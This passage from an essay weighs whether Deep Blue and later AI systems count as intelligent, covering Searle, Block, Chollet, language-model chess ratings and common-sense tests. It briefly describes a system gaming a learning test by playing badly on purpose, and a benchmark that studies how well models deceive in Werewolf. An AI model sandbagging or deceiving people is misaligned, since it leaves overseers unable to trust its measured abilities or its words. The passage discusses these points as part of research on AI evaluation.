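The philosopher John Searle raised an objection that has little to do with search. In a 1999 review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil in the New York Review of Books, he argued that the symbols inside Deep Blue stood for pieces and moves only because people interpreted them that way, and that they could just as well have stood for baseball plays or dance steps.

Searle supported this with a thought experiment, the Chess Room. A man who does not know chess is locked in a room. People outside pass in symbols that represent chess positions, though he does not know this. He looks up each one in a rule book and passes back the symbols it prescribes. If the book is good enough, he wins, and the people outside conclude that he understands chess. He does not, and Searle argued that if following the rules does not give the man an understanding of chess, running them as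 a program cannot give a computer one either.

Kurzweil replied in a letter to the New York Review of Books that the man is only a small part of the system, and that the understanding belongs to the whole, including the program and all the notes the man would have to make. He pointed out that he understands English although none of his neurons do. Searle answered that neither the man nor the whole computer has any way to get from the symbols to their meaning. But the dispute is about whether the whole can have an understanding that its parts lack, and on that question McDermott's argument about neurons favours Kurzweil.

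Chess is also an awkward example for Searle. The word "hamburger" refers to something outside the conversation, but van Gelder observes that nothing outside the board affects a game of chess. Someone who learned the game with different names for the pieces, and never heard the word "chess", would still be playing chess, because a bishop is defined by how it moves. A system that handles its symbols exactly as the rules require may therefore have captured most of their meaning. It would still lack much of what Kasparov knew, such as that chess is a game and that losing would be humiliating.

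If Searle is right, his argument applies to every computer program, so it gives no reason to rate search below other methods. He said that neural networks made no difference, because an ordinary symbol-handling machine can carry out any computation that they can. He also allowed that a chess computer has more intelligence than Kasparov in a loose sense that depends on how people choose to describe it, because it gets better results, but he denied that it has any mental life. He had been blunter in *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report carried by The Spokesman-Review in February 1996, where he asked whether the computer worried that its wife was bored by long games and said that human intelligence requires consciousness.

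Hofstadter cared about method because he wanted to know how people think. In a magazine profile excerpted in The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013), he complained that very few researchers were still interested in that question. He thought Deep Blue's good chess revealed nothing about how humans play. This is a fair criticism of Deep Blue as a model of human thought, but it does not settle whether the machine was intelligent.

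Van Gelder took a position between those who feared Deep Blue as a superhuman mind and those who saw it as an overgrown cash register. He distinguished formal intelligence, which works in self-contained domains with exact rules, from common sense, which works where nobody can list the options or say in advance what is relevant. He concluded that Deep Blue had a significant measure of intelligence in one formal domain "and none in all others". McDermott reached a similar verdict, but van Gelder was more willing to say that the machine really thought about its moves.

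### Three definitions and four players

These writers used at least three definitions of intelligence. The psychologist Christopher Chabris, in *Brave New Chess World* (1997), defined it by result and thought it irrelevant how a player produces intelligent behaviour. He noted that chess masters who saw the second and sixth games without knowing the players would take Deep Blue for the grandmaster and Kasparov for the computer. In 1996, Simon defined intelligence by how a player finds its moves. He said that human thought consists of recognition and selective search, and that Deep Blue was thinking because it did both, though in different proportions.

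The third definition requires understanding what the moves mean. Searle's version depends on consciousness, which no chess result could reveal. The computer scientist Ernest Davis suggested a testable version in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Writing after the 1996 match, he pointed out that Deep Blue could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. It had applied the rule for moving bishops billions of times but could not use it for anything else.

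The table applies the three definitions to four players, using Davis's version of the third.

| Player | By result | By method | By grasp of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A giant table listing the best move in every position | Intelligent | Not intelligent, because it only looks up an answer | Not intelligent |
| Deep Blue | Intelligent | Arguably intelligent, because it works out moves in new positions | Not intelligent |
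| A grandmaster recalling studied positions | Intelligent | Intelligent if the grandmaster adapts what he recalls, doubtful if he only repeats it | Intelligent |
| A neural network that plays strongly without search | Intelligent | Arguably intelligent, because it generalises from examples | Not intelligent |

The first column has no negative answers, which is a reason to distrust it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a man named Jones who plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's moves against the second, and the second's replies against the first. He wins one game and loses the other, or draws both, so he always scores one point out of two. Jones gets a grandmaster's result without needing to know anything about chess except how to move the pieces.

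A defender of the definition by result can answer that Jones would fail against a single opponent, so he lacks the ability to find good moves in whatever position he meets, while the giant table has it. Shannon described such a table in 1950 and dismissed it as impractical because it would need roughly 10⁴³ entries. Block's own example was a conversation machine. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's remarks are all sensible. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and types the next line. Block concluded that it could reply sensibly to anything but would have "the intelligence of a toaster".

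The obvious objection is that such a table would be too big to build. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimated that a table for an hour's conversation would need about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries, far more than the visible universe could hold. Block replied that a definition has to give the right answer in any case we can coherently describe, even if nobody could build it. Small tables of this kind already exist in chess. Deep Blue had them for endgames, and few people would say that it was at its most intelligent when it looked up a move in one.

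Block also considered an amendment suggested by Dennett, which counts sensible behaviour as intelligent only if the system avoids an explosion in the number of possibilities it must handle. He pointed out that this is already a condition on how the system works, not just on how it behaves. The condition is also ambiguous. If the system has to avoid the explosion altogether, Deep Blue fails, because its work multiplied with every extra ply, and human beings might fail as well. If the system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough to be useful, Deep Blue passes, but so might a large enough table.

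Block attributed all the intelligence in his machine to the people who wrote the replies. That explanation does not apply to chess, because a program could fill in the whole table by working backwards from checkmate, without anyone judging a position. But Block also held that looking up an answer is too simple a process to count as intelligent, so the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by accident. This second reason does apply to chess.

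McDermott objected that a table might be an intelligent program in another form. If someone ran a strong engine on every possible position and stored its choices, the resulting table would play exactly as the engine does. McDermott argued that we should then credit the table with whatever mental states we credit to the engine. He is right that the triviality of the lookup is not enough reason to dismiss the table. But it seems more natural to say that the engine did the thinking and the table recorded it, much as a lecturer works out what to say and a recording only stores it.

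Strong players recite the first ten or fifteen moves of many games from memory, much as a lookup table would, so looking things up is not always a sign of stupidity. Kasparov's mistake in the sixth game was probably a failure of recall. But the table cannot use a remembered position that only resembles the one on the board, because that requires judging whether the differences matter. Dennett discusses a proposal by the former champion Bobby Fischer to shuffle the pieces on the back row before each game, which would make memorised openings almost useless. A table for ordinary chess would then usually have no entry even for the starting position, while a grandmaster could still apply general principles and Deep Blue could still search.

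The neural network that Google DeepMind published in 2024 is a hard case for the 1997 objection because it does not search. It scored each legal move directly and played at grandmaster strength in fast online games. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in the WNYC Studios interview *Geoffrey Hinton* that making computers good at chess had required giving them intuition. Deep Blue is a counterexample to that claim, but "intuition" suits this network better. With 270 million adjustable numbers, the network could not hold a separate answer for each of 10⁴³ positions, so it must have learned patterns that apply across positions. Some philosophers have proposed this kind of compression as an extra requirement for intelligence, which would exclude the giant table. Even so, the network produced only scores for moves and would have failed Davis's questions as completely as Deep Blue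 did.

Defining intelligence by method handles these cases best, although nobody has said exactly which methods qualify. Block admitted that he could not specify the "richness" of processing that his table lacked, but he insisted that the method need not be human. It would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved as we do but their minds worked differently. By that standard, searching differently from Kasparov does not count against Deep Blue. Its narrowness and its inability to use its knowledge for anything but choosing a move are better reasons to doubt its intelligence.

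### Moving the goalposts

Each time a machine masters a task, some people decide that the task never needed intelligence. Kurzweil predicted this about chess before the match, and Dennett complained about it afterwards. Critics had told Dennett that machines do not play chess as people do, or do not really play it at all, and he asked what would count as really playing. In 1996 the forecaster Paul Saffo was already asking for "the new arbitrary measure", and suggested Go or filling in a tax form without provoking an audit. AlphaGo met the Go standard twenty years later, but people still disagreed about whether such machines were intelligent.

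It is unfair to change a standard only because a machine has met it. During the 1997 match, a New York Times editorial listed qualities that might still be uniquely human, including creativity, moral judgement and even the ability to be intimidated by Deep Blue. Dennett mocked the last of these, and it is hard to see why anyone would have valued it before the machine existed.

Sometimes, however, a machine's success shows that the standard was bad. In 1979 Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue then beat the champion, though it couldn't discuss poetry or even chess. Anyone who still held Hofstadter's view would have had to conclude that Deep Blue had general intelligence, despite seeing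 no other sign of it. It was more reasonable to give up the view, just as a doctor stops relying on a symptom after finding it in healthy people.

The date a critic first raised an objection can help show whether it was an excuse for Kasparov's loss. Searle published his original argument about symbols in 1980 and Block published his in 1981, so neither invented his objection after the match. Van Gelder traces the demand for conversation and a wide range of skills back to Descartes. According to Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord published "Chess Is Too Easy" less than a year after the match, but that timing does not make his objection wrong.

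People who abandon a failed test should also be more cautious about the next one, but at first Hofstadter was not. The Spokesman-Review reported in 1996 that he now considered chess a less lofty pursuit than music or writing, which he said required a soul. This was the same kind of claim that had just failed for chess. By 2023 he had changed his mind about the machines. In an interview excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, and named Deep Blue, Go programs, translation and computer-written poetry among the causes. He was especially surprised that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction.

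Davis thought that events had thoroughly disproved Hofstadter's 1979 prediction but that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. Davis added that this point would stand even if a later program overcame Kasparov's advantage, as Deep Blue did in 1997. People who can think abstractly may well have abilities that Deep Blue lacked, but after that match Hofstadter's defenders could no longer use Kasparov's earlier victory as evidence.

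People can also relax their standards for calling a machine intelligent. In 1958 Simon and his colleagues wanted a program that made good moves for the right reasons. In 1996 he admitted that he had not expected brute force to take computers so far, but he still described Deep Blue as thinking.

The demand for breadth can be questioned in the same way. McDermott faulted Deep Blue for being unable to talk about its own games, and van Gelder thought that machines might need centuries to acquire common sense. Language models, which are trained on text to produce text, can now discuss chess, poetry and most other subjects. Anyone who dismissed Deep Blue for lacking breadth should either credit these models for meeting that standard or explain what was wrong with the standard.

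## Skill at one game and general ability

McDermott faulted Deep Blue for its narrowness, a criticism that assumes skill at one task differs from general ability. Skill at a task is how well a system performs it. General ability is the capacity to do well at many tasks, including ones nobody prepared the system for. Without that last condition, a company could combine a thousand programs, each for a different task, and call the result general, even though it would fail at any other task.

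AI researchers have pursued both skill at particular tasks and general ability. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) contrasts two definitions of the field. Marvin Minsky defined it in 1968 as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. McCarthy's definition, as later paraphrased, was getting machines to do tasks they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for. Deep Blue meets only Minsky's definition.

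A machine does not have to be good at everything to count as general, because general ability comes in degrees and even people have limits. Chollet compares it with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but no human body can cope with the surface of Venus. Human minds have similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but they do badly when asked for the longest route, and they can hardly handle shapes in four dimensions.

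### How builders can buy skill

A system can score highly at a known task because of the knowledge its builders gave it, how much it practiced, or how well it turns knowledge and practice into new skills. Chollet calls only the last of these "intelligence". He objects to tests of skill because builders can raise the score as high as they like with knowledge and practice alone.

Deep Blue's skill came mostly from fast chips and from knowledge its builders supplied as 8,000 hand-made patterns. Chollet holds that the intelligence in such a program belongs to the engineers, and that the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

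To show how practice can do the same, he describes a very simple learning program. It stores situations from a game together with a good action for each. When it meets a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the action. It plays badly with a few hundred examples but well with enough of them. How it handles new situations has not improved, though, because it still copies the nearest example.

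Chollet says that this program could master any game for which someone can generate unlimited data. In chess that is true only in principle, because moving one pawn by one square can turn a winning move into a losing one, so the program would need to store an impossibly large number of positions. AlphaZero's network generalises to positions it has never seen, but only within the game it has practised. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) cites the psychologist Gary Marcus's observation that AlphaZero cannot play variations of its games without more training. AlphaZero's developers also gave it the rules and the idea of tree search.

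AlphaZero played 44 million practice games in nine hours. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play 182,500, so AlphaZero's total amounts to about 240 such lifetimes. Chollet's measure counts experience, so on his view AlphaZero learned inefficiently, even though it learned quickly. The comparison is not quite fair, because a human beginner already knows how to plan, has probably played other games and can read a book about openings. Chollet wants to count such prior knowledge too, but nobody knows how to measure it in a person.

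Chollet illustrates the limits of skill gained through massive training with OpenAI Five, a program that trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in 2019. Within days of its public release, ordinary players had found strategies that reliably beat it. Chollet calls the program very brittle. That is harsh, since Canaan and colleagues report that it won 99.4 percent of its competitive games against the public, but they also report that one team beat it ten times in a row. A human team would probably have changed its approach well before the tenth loss.

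This argument also explains why chess skill impresses us in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays well must have learned it with abilities that are useful for other things too. An engine does not acquire its skill this way. Chollet concludes that skill at a single task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to learn many new ones. In his view, people who complain about moving goalposts are confusing the researchers' intelligence with their program's. Grandmasters also owe part of their skill to many years of practice, so human skill at chess is weaker evidence of general ability than people tend to assume.

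Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning. By this measure, an old grandmaster who could no longer learn anything new would seem to have little intelligence left, even if he still found brilliant moves in positions that nobody had seen before. Chollet could reply that working out a new position is a small act of learning, but then an engine's search might count as learning too, and only the engine's narrowness would separate it from the grandmaster.

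Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want the system to do the task originally specified. A hospital buying software to read one kind of scan needs to know how well it reads those scans, not how quickly it could learn other tasks. General ability matters when the system will face situations its builders did not foresee.

### One game in a sum over many

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula for general ability. They started from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an environment is anything in which a system can act and receive rewards, such as a maze or a game against an opponent. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, give the formula as

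Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the system, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the system can expect there. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for more. Some such weighting is needed because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would make the sum infinite.

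The table compares a perfect chess specialist with a moderately capable generalist in four environments. The complexity values are invented and far smaller than realistic ones, and the rewards range from 0 to 1.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A small maze | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.8 |
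| Noughts and crosses | 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 8 | 0.0039 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.0039 | 0.375 |

The generalist scores nearly a hundred times as much, even though it plays chess very badly. The gap would be far larger with realistic complexities, because a program containing the rules of chess would probably need at least 1,000 bits, which would give chess a weight of at most about 10⁻³⁰¹.

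That tiny number is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula counts every complicated task, even speaking English, for almost nothing. More importantly, the formula adds up results from many environments. If 1,000 environments had equal weights, a machine that played perfect chess and could do nothing else would score only 0.001. A specialist can do well only if the weights favour its speciality. This is possible even with Legg and Hutter's weights, because they depend on program length, which varies with the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the chess program would be very short, so chess would get a large weight.

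Schaul and colleagues point out two practical problems. No program can calculate K for every environment, and the formula ignores time, so a system that needed a million years for each move would score as well as one that made the same moves instantly. The formula also defines intelligence purely by results, so a lookup table like Block's would get an excellent score if it were large enough to cover every environment.

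Schaul and colleagues proposed a version that people could run, using games. A computer would generate games at random from a language for describing rules, favoring those with short descriptions and running times. A system's score would be its average reward over these games, and would become more accurate as it played more of them. In each game, the system would have a fixed amount of time to divide between learning and being tested, and only the test would count. They considered rewarding improvement instead, but a system could exploit that by playing badly on purpose at the start.

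Deep Blue would score almost nothing on such a test. AlphaZero's learning method might do well in games of perfect information if it had time for millions of practice games. Researchers have tried something similar in the General Video Game AI Competition, where programs play arcade-style games they have not seen before. Success at unfamiliar games is much better evidence of general ability than one famous match, but a test made only of games leaves out every task that has no score.

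### What would make a contest fair

A separate problem is that people and machines rarely compete on equal terms. Canaan and colleagues list seven ways a contest can be fair or unfair. The table shows how each applies to the 1997 match.

| Kind of fairness | What it compares | Deep Blue and Kasparov |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What each side can see | Equal, since both knew the whole position |
| Output | How each side can act | Nearly equal, since a person moved the pieces for Deep Blue |
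| Experience | Time spent playing | Hard to compare: Kasparov had played for decades, and Deep Blue drew on 700,000 games by other people |
| Knowledge | Access to reference material | Favoured Deep Blue, which consulted stored openings and endgames during play |
| Computing power | Speed and amount of calculation | Favoured Deep Blue in positions examined, though a brain is hard to measure |
| Psychology | Tiredness, fear and other states | Favoured Deep Blue |
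| Common sense | General knowledge of the world | Favoured Kasparov, but had little use at the board |

Kasparov also complained that he had not been able to study Deep Blue's earlier games, while its builders could study his.

Input and output matter more in video games. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II in private matches, in which it could observe the whole map at once, apart from areas that the game hides from both sides. The developers then made it move a camera around the map, as a human player must, and it lost a public match to one of the same professionals. The camera may have made the difference, though a single loss does not prove it, so reports of a match should include its conditions as well as the result.

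Canaan and colleagues argue that removing the inequalities one at a time leads to absurd results. If Deep Blue may consult stored openings, perhaps Kasparov should have an opening book, then a second board on which to try out moves, and finally a chess engine, so that two engines would be playing each other. Critics could also forbid the machine its tables, then its search, and eventually all calculation. They conclude that a completely fair contest would need a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human.

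Canaan and colleagues are right that no contest can be fair in every respect, but most questions do not require that. It does not matter that Kasparov could get nervous if the question is which side finds better moves, but AlphaZero's 44 million games matter a great deal if the question is which side makes better use of limited experience. Canaan and colleagues also note that spectators call it skill when a human player knows more openings, calculates further or stays calmer, but call the same advantages unfair in a machine. An advantage that spoils a game, such as very fast reactions, may be what users want from a machine in practical work.

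### Language models at the board

Unlike chess engines, language models can write programs, translate and discuss chess, but nobody built the best-known ones to play it. After 1997 researchers used chess less often to measure progress in AI, but *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) describes the game's return as a test for these general systems. Chess has clear rules, an engine can check the answers, and the difficulty ranges from naming the piece on a square to judging a whole position. The paper tested the models of the time on 3,500 such questions and found persistent weaknesses at every level.

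Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, tested more than 50 models in complete games. On each turn a model could request the board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. It had no record of earlier moves. It lost if it gave three invalid replies in a row or went through ten exchanges without moving. The first opponent picked legal moves at random, and each model played it 30 times.

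Shannon had usually checkmated such an opponent within five moves, but many of the models could not beat it at all. Ordinary models won an average of 0.7 percent of their games and lost 72 percent through invalid replies. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, won 45 percent. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 of its games at medium effort.

The researchers then matched a few of the better models against a chess engine with adjustable strength, whose makers had estimated each level's rating from games on Chess.com. They gave each model the rating at which the Elo formula would have predicted its actual total score. The best result was about 758, for o3 at low effort, slightly above the average player's rating on the site. The researchers did not rate o3 at medium effort this way, so other settings might have done better even at the time.

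In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play more than 800 games. Some models had to answer at once, others could reason first, and some played "blindfold", with only a list of the moves so far. None beat Maia-1100, an engine that plays like an amateur, and a few finished below a player that moved at random, mainly because they forfeited games by giving illegal or badly formatted moves.

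The best language models were accurate on the rules. o3 listed a piece's legal moves correctly about 98.5 percent of the time, but it solved only 56 percent of a set of chess puzzles. Maia-1100 solved 75 percent, and every language model except o3 solved fewer than 15 percent. Identifying legal moves was therefore a small part of the problem.

These results are already out of date. In October 2026, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen) reported ratings for more recent models. Each model played 32 games, four against each of eight engines, and the researchers tied the results to ratings on the website Lichess. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro was rated 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol 2071. The median grandmaster on Lichess is rated 2730 in fast games. By the Elo formula, Gemini would score between four and five points in 100 games against such a player. This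 makes Gemini a strong amateur, although the grandmasters earned their ratings with only a few minutes for each game, while the models were set to reason at length.

### Why the ratings disagree

These ratings come from different pools of players, so they can't be combined to show that language models rose from 758 to 2201 in ten months. The model o3 alone has at least four ratings. Besides the two tests above, the anonymous public leaderboard chessbenchllm rates it on a scale based on slow games at Lichess, and the news site Chessdom gives the organisers' estimate from an exhibition tournament that o3 won in 2025.

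| Source | Rating of o3 | Basis of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Kolasani and colleagues | 758 (low effort) | Engine levels matched to Chess.com |
| chessbenchllm | 1334 | Engines matched to slow games on Lichess |
| Chessdom | 1686 | Organisers' estimate of a human rating |
| Liu and colleagues | 1948 | Games within the test's own pool |

The highest rating, o3's 1948, does not indicate the strongest play, because ratings in its pool were inflated. The random player was rated 1524 in that pool, and Maia-1100 was rated 2220, although it plays at about 1600 on Lichess. On chessbenchllm's scale, the random player is rated 400.

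Differences of scale do not explain every disagreement. Bhaskar and colleagues and chessbenchllm both use Lichess ratings, and they nearly agree on Gemini 3.1 Pro, rating it 2201 and 2178 respectively. But they rate GPT-5.6-Sol 2071 and 1587 at the same effort setting. A difference in scale would have shifted both models' ratings. Chance is also unlikely to explain the whole gap, since chessbenchllm's 95 percent interval for GPT-5.6-Sol has an upper limit of 1758.

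The way each test presents the board and treats illegal moves may account for much of the rest. On chessbenchllm, 98.7 percent of GPT-5.6-Sol's moves were legal at the first attempt. If mistakes are equally likely on every move, it has a 41 percent chance of attempting at least one illegal move in a game where it makes 40 moves. A test that allows another try will give such a model a much better rating than one that counts the game as lost. Ratings of specialised models also disagree. A small Princeton model built to play chess and explain its moves has a rating of 2697 from its makers, but *CHSM8* (2026), a paper about a competing model, lists it at 2354.

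Ratings are safer to compare within a single scale. On chessbenchllm, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released in November 2026, has the highest rating of any language model, 2243. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is rated 1996 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is rated 1867. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating is based on only 13 games, and its true rating could plausibly be anywhere from 2038 to 2449. Even so, that whole range is well above the range for o3, released 19 months earlier. General models have improved greatly at chess, by roughly 900 points on this scale.

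### Chess, poker and Werewolf

Google DeepMind now uses chess as a benchmark again, although it had already shown with AlphaZero that it could build a strong chess engine. In 2025 it launched Game Arena with Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, to have language models play one another. In the announcement *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, product manager Kelly (2026) says that chess tests reasoning, adaptation and long-term planning. Games also get harder as the opponents improve, whereas a written test can no longer distinguish between models once they answer nearly every question correctly.

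A fixed starting position still lets models rely on familiar openings. According to *Game Arena* (2026), a paper about the platform, the models all favoured the Sicilian Defence, so the organisers added a version that tests them in other openings. *Game Arena* also reports a Stockfish analysis showing that the stronger models gained their advantage mostly after the opening, where memory helps less. As of February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led with a rating of 1325, and xAI's Grok 4 was rated 773.

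Kelly claims that the models play by pattern recognition and "intuition", much as people do, and that their written reasoning includes familiar ideas such as king safety. Language models do examine far fewer positions than Stockfish. But a model trained on thousands of chess books would write about king safety whether or not it influenced the move, so these references are weak evidence that the model thinks as people do.

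In February 2026 Google DeepMind added poker and Werewolf, because chess is a game of perfect information and people seldom have perfect information when they make real decisions. Poker players cannot see one another's cards, so they have to estimate an opponent's hand from how that opponent bets, and a good decision can still lose money. In Werewolf, villagers talk and vote to identify the werewolves hidden among them, who lie to avoid discovery. Kelly says Werewolf tests communication and negotiation, and lets researchers study, without harm to anyone, how well a model deceives or detects deception.

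Game Arena had grown to ten games by November 2026, including checkers and Dots and Boxes. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) gives chess ratings for 39 models, with the weakest set at zero. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1648, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 1459 and GPT-6 Astra with 1437, while Claude Fable 5.2 has 1315. Google's models hold six of the top eight places, and Google also runs Game Arena, just as IBM was both Kasparov's opponent and his match's sponsor. But bias in the platform probably doesn't explain Google's lead, because chessbenchllm and the Princeton researchers also rank Gemini models above other companies' general models at chess.

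Differences in computing power are a more serious complication. Gemini 4 Carbon produced about 16,000 tokens (pieces of text) per move, seven times as many as Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra's moves cost about 31 cents each, while those of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which played about equally well, cost 4 cents. The ranking shows how well each model played with the computing power it used, and it might change if they all had the same budget.

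Testing machines on ten games is closer to what Schaul and colleagues proposed than testing them on chess alone. But these games are well known and publicly listed, so a company could train its models on each of them. New games chosen at random would be much harder to prepare for.

### What a chess rating is evidence for

A chess engine's rating is excellent evidence of how well it will play chess but almost no evidence of anything else, because its builders chose chess in advance and put all their effort into it. A low-rated engine is no less intelligent in general than a high-rated one, since neither can do anything but play chess.

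A language model's chess rating can be evidence of general ability, but only to the extent that the model wasn't trained specially for chess. The Princeton researchers started with a small general language model that had seen little chess, connected it to a chess network and trained the combination on chess positions. By their measurements, it then played more than 600 rating points better than GPT-5.6-Sol, but nobody would conclude that it was more capable in general. Companies seldom publish enough about their training data to show how much of a model's chess skill comes from special training.

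Chess skill can also appear unintentionally in a model without much general ability. Of OpenAI's 2023 models, GPT-4 was more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct at most tasks but far worse at chess. On chessbenchllm, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is rated 1643 and GPT-4 is rated 6, well below the random player. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes GPT-3.5's chess to memorised patterns.

There is some evidence that chess and other kinds of reasoning are connected in language models. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model on chess, its rating in their pool rose from 1335 to 1776, and it also improved at programming, mathematics and logic puzzles. But part of its training material came from games by other models, including their written reasoning, so it may have learned to reason more carefully from that material rather than from chess itself. The model also played worse when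 the researchers stopped giving it a list of legal moves. The share of its moves that Stockfish ranked among the best three fell from 40 percent to 20 percent.

In 2025, o3 could explain the rules of chess and write computer programs, but it lost to an engine that plays like an amateur. A person with the same knowledge would probably have played better, so the loss showed that a model can do some tasks well and still lack related skills that people would expect it to have. The higher ratings of 2026 show that this gap has narrowed, but not whether the models became better at reasoning or only at chess. Researchers could test this by changing the rules slightly, for instance by letting knights move three squares instead of two along the longer side of their move, and measuring how much worse the models play.

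## How a chess decision differs from most important decisions

A machine's skill at chess would be a reason to trust it with other decisions if those decisions were enough like choosing a chess move. In December 2019 the economist Gary Smith described and rejected a popular argument for trusting machines in Oxford University Press's *AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think*, an article on the publisher's blog. The argument has two steps:

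1. Machines beat the best human players at chess, Go and the quiz show Jeopardy!, so they are more intelligent than people.
2. Because machines are more intelligent than people, they should make our important decisions.

Smith wrote that deciding whether to accept a job, sell a stock or buy a house is very different from seeing that a bishop move gives checkmate. He thought the machines' "freakish skill" at board games involved no wisdom, common sense or critical thinking. He compared them to Nigel Richards, who memorised the French Scrabble dictionary and twice won the French-language world championship without knowing what the words meant. Smith also argued, with a demonstration on random data, that a computer cannot recognise a meaningless coincidence. He added that people cannot catch a computer's mistakes if they do not know how it reached its answer.

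The article wrongly dates AlphaGo's victory over Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player, to 2016. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol that year and Ke Jie in 2017. The error does not affect the argument.

Most of Smith's reasons count against step 1. An argument that machines are stupid gets weaker each time they learn to do something new, and his main example was already out of date when he published it. Step 2 would be doubtful even if machines were brilliant. A brilliant physicist with no medical training should not choose a patient's cancer treatment, and a clever adviser whose goals differ from the client's may do more harm than a dull one.

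### The tree and the axe

Smith's example was "I can't cut that tree down with that axe; it is too thick." Here "it" means the tree, but if the last word is changed to "small", "it" means the axe. Researchers call such pairs of sentences Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published one in 1972. Smith wrote that people understand them immediately, but that they are very difficult for computers because computers have no experience of the world. He also cited Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who asked how machines can take over the world when they can't work out what "it" refers to.

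The computer scientist Hector Levesque had proposed in 2010 that such sentences should replace Turing's imitation game as a test of machines. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random, so a program that ignores the changed word gets about half of them right. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that no program did much better than chance at a competition in 2016, but that one reached 72.5 percent on a standard set of 273 sentences in May 2019 and another reached 90.1 percent that November. Smith's article appeared the following month. By then, researchers had written a harder test of the same kind, WinoGrande, on which people score 94 percent. GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on it in 2023, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

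In their history of the challenge, Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had developed it with Levesque, hold that solving these sentences is no substitute for commonsense reasoning, let alone intelligence. Hofstadter had warned Davis in a February 2011 email that the challenge would produce clever brute-force methods for one narrow kind of sentence. Levesque's test relied on the same unstated assumption as using chess to test intelligence, that a machine must do a task with the abilities people use for it. Smith's use of the test was safer, because failing an easy task is stronger evidence that a machine lacks an ability than passing is that it has one. But once the programs stopped failing, his example gave no reason to distrust them.

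Newer tests of common sense still catch some models out. In February 2026 people on social media began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that even the answer "drive" proves little, since a model might simply favour driving in all such questions. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday problems in which a tiny change removes the hidden requirement. Replacing a couch with a lamp, for example, means that the object is no longer too heavy to carry. They scored each model by

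S = p_A − p_R,

where p_A is how often it chose the more demanding option when the requirement applied, and p_R is how often it chose that option when the requirement did not apply. A model that always chose the demanding option would score 1 − 1 = 0, despite being right every time the requirement applied.

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but in 18 percent of cases it identified requirements that did not exist, so it scored 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. The human raters scored 0.87, and of the ten models only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only problems on which the raters largely agreed. Companies have released stronger models since. People who distrust machines for lacking everyday common sense are therefore relying on a gap that was already small in early 2026.

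The method of scoring matters for serious decisions too. If judges were scored only on how often they released someone who went on to commit a crime, a judge who jailed every defendant before trial would have a perfect score.

### What chess supplies

Kasparov gave a better reason than Smith did for treating chess as a special case. He wrote in *There's No Shame in Losing to a Machine* (2017) that chess has strict rules and a clear goal, while business, education and investing have no such framework. This difference would remain no matter how clever machines became. The table compares chess with three important decisions: whether to release a defendant on bail, which cancer treatment to give, and whether to launch a military strike.

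| What chess has | Chess | Bail | Cancer treatment | Military strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed objective | Checkmate | Public safety and attendance at court, against the liberty of someone not yet convicted | Longer life, against side effects | Often disputed, and may change during a war |
| Perfect information | Yes | No: nobody knows what the defendant will do | No: scans miss small tumours | No: the enemy hides and deceives |
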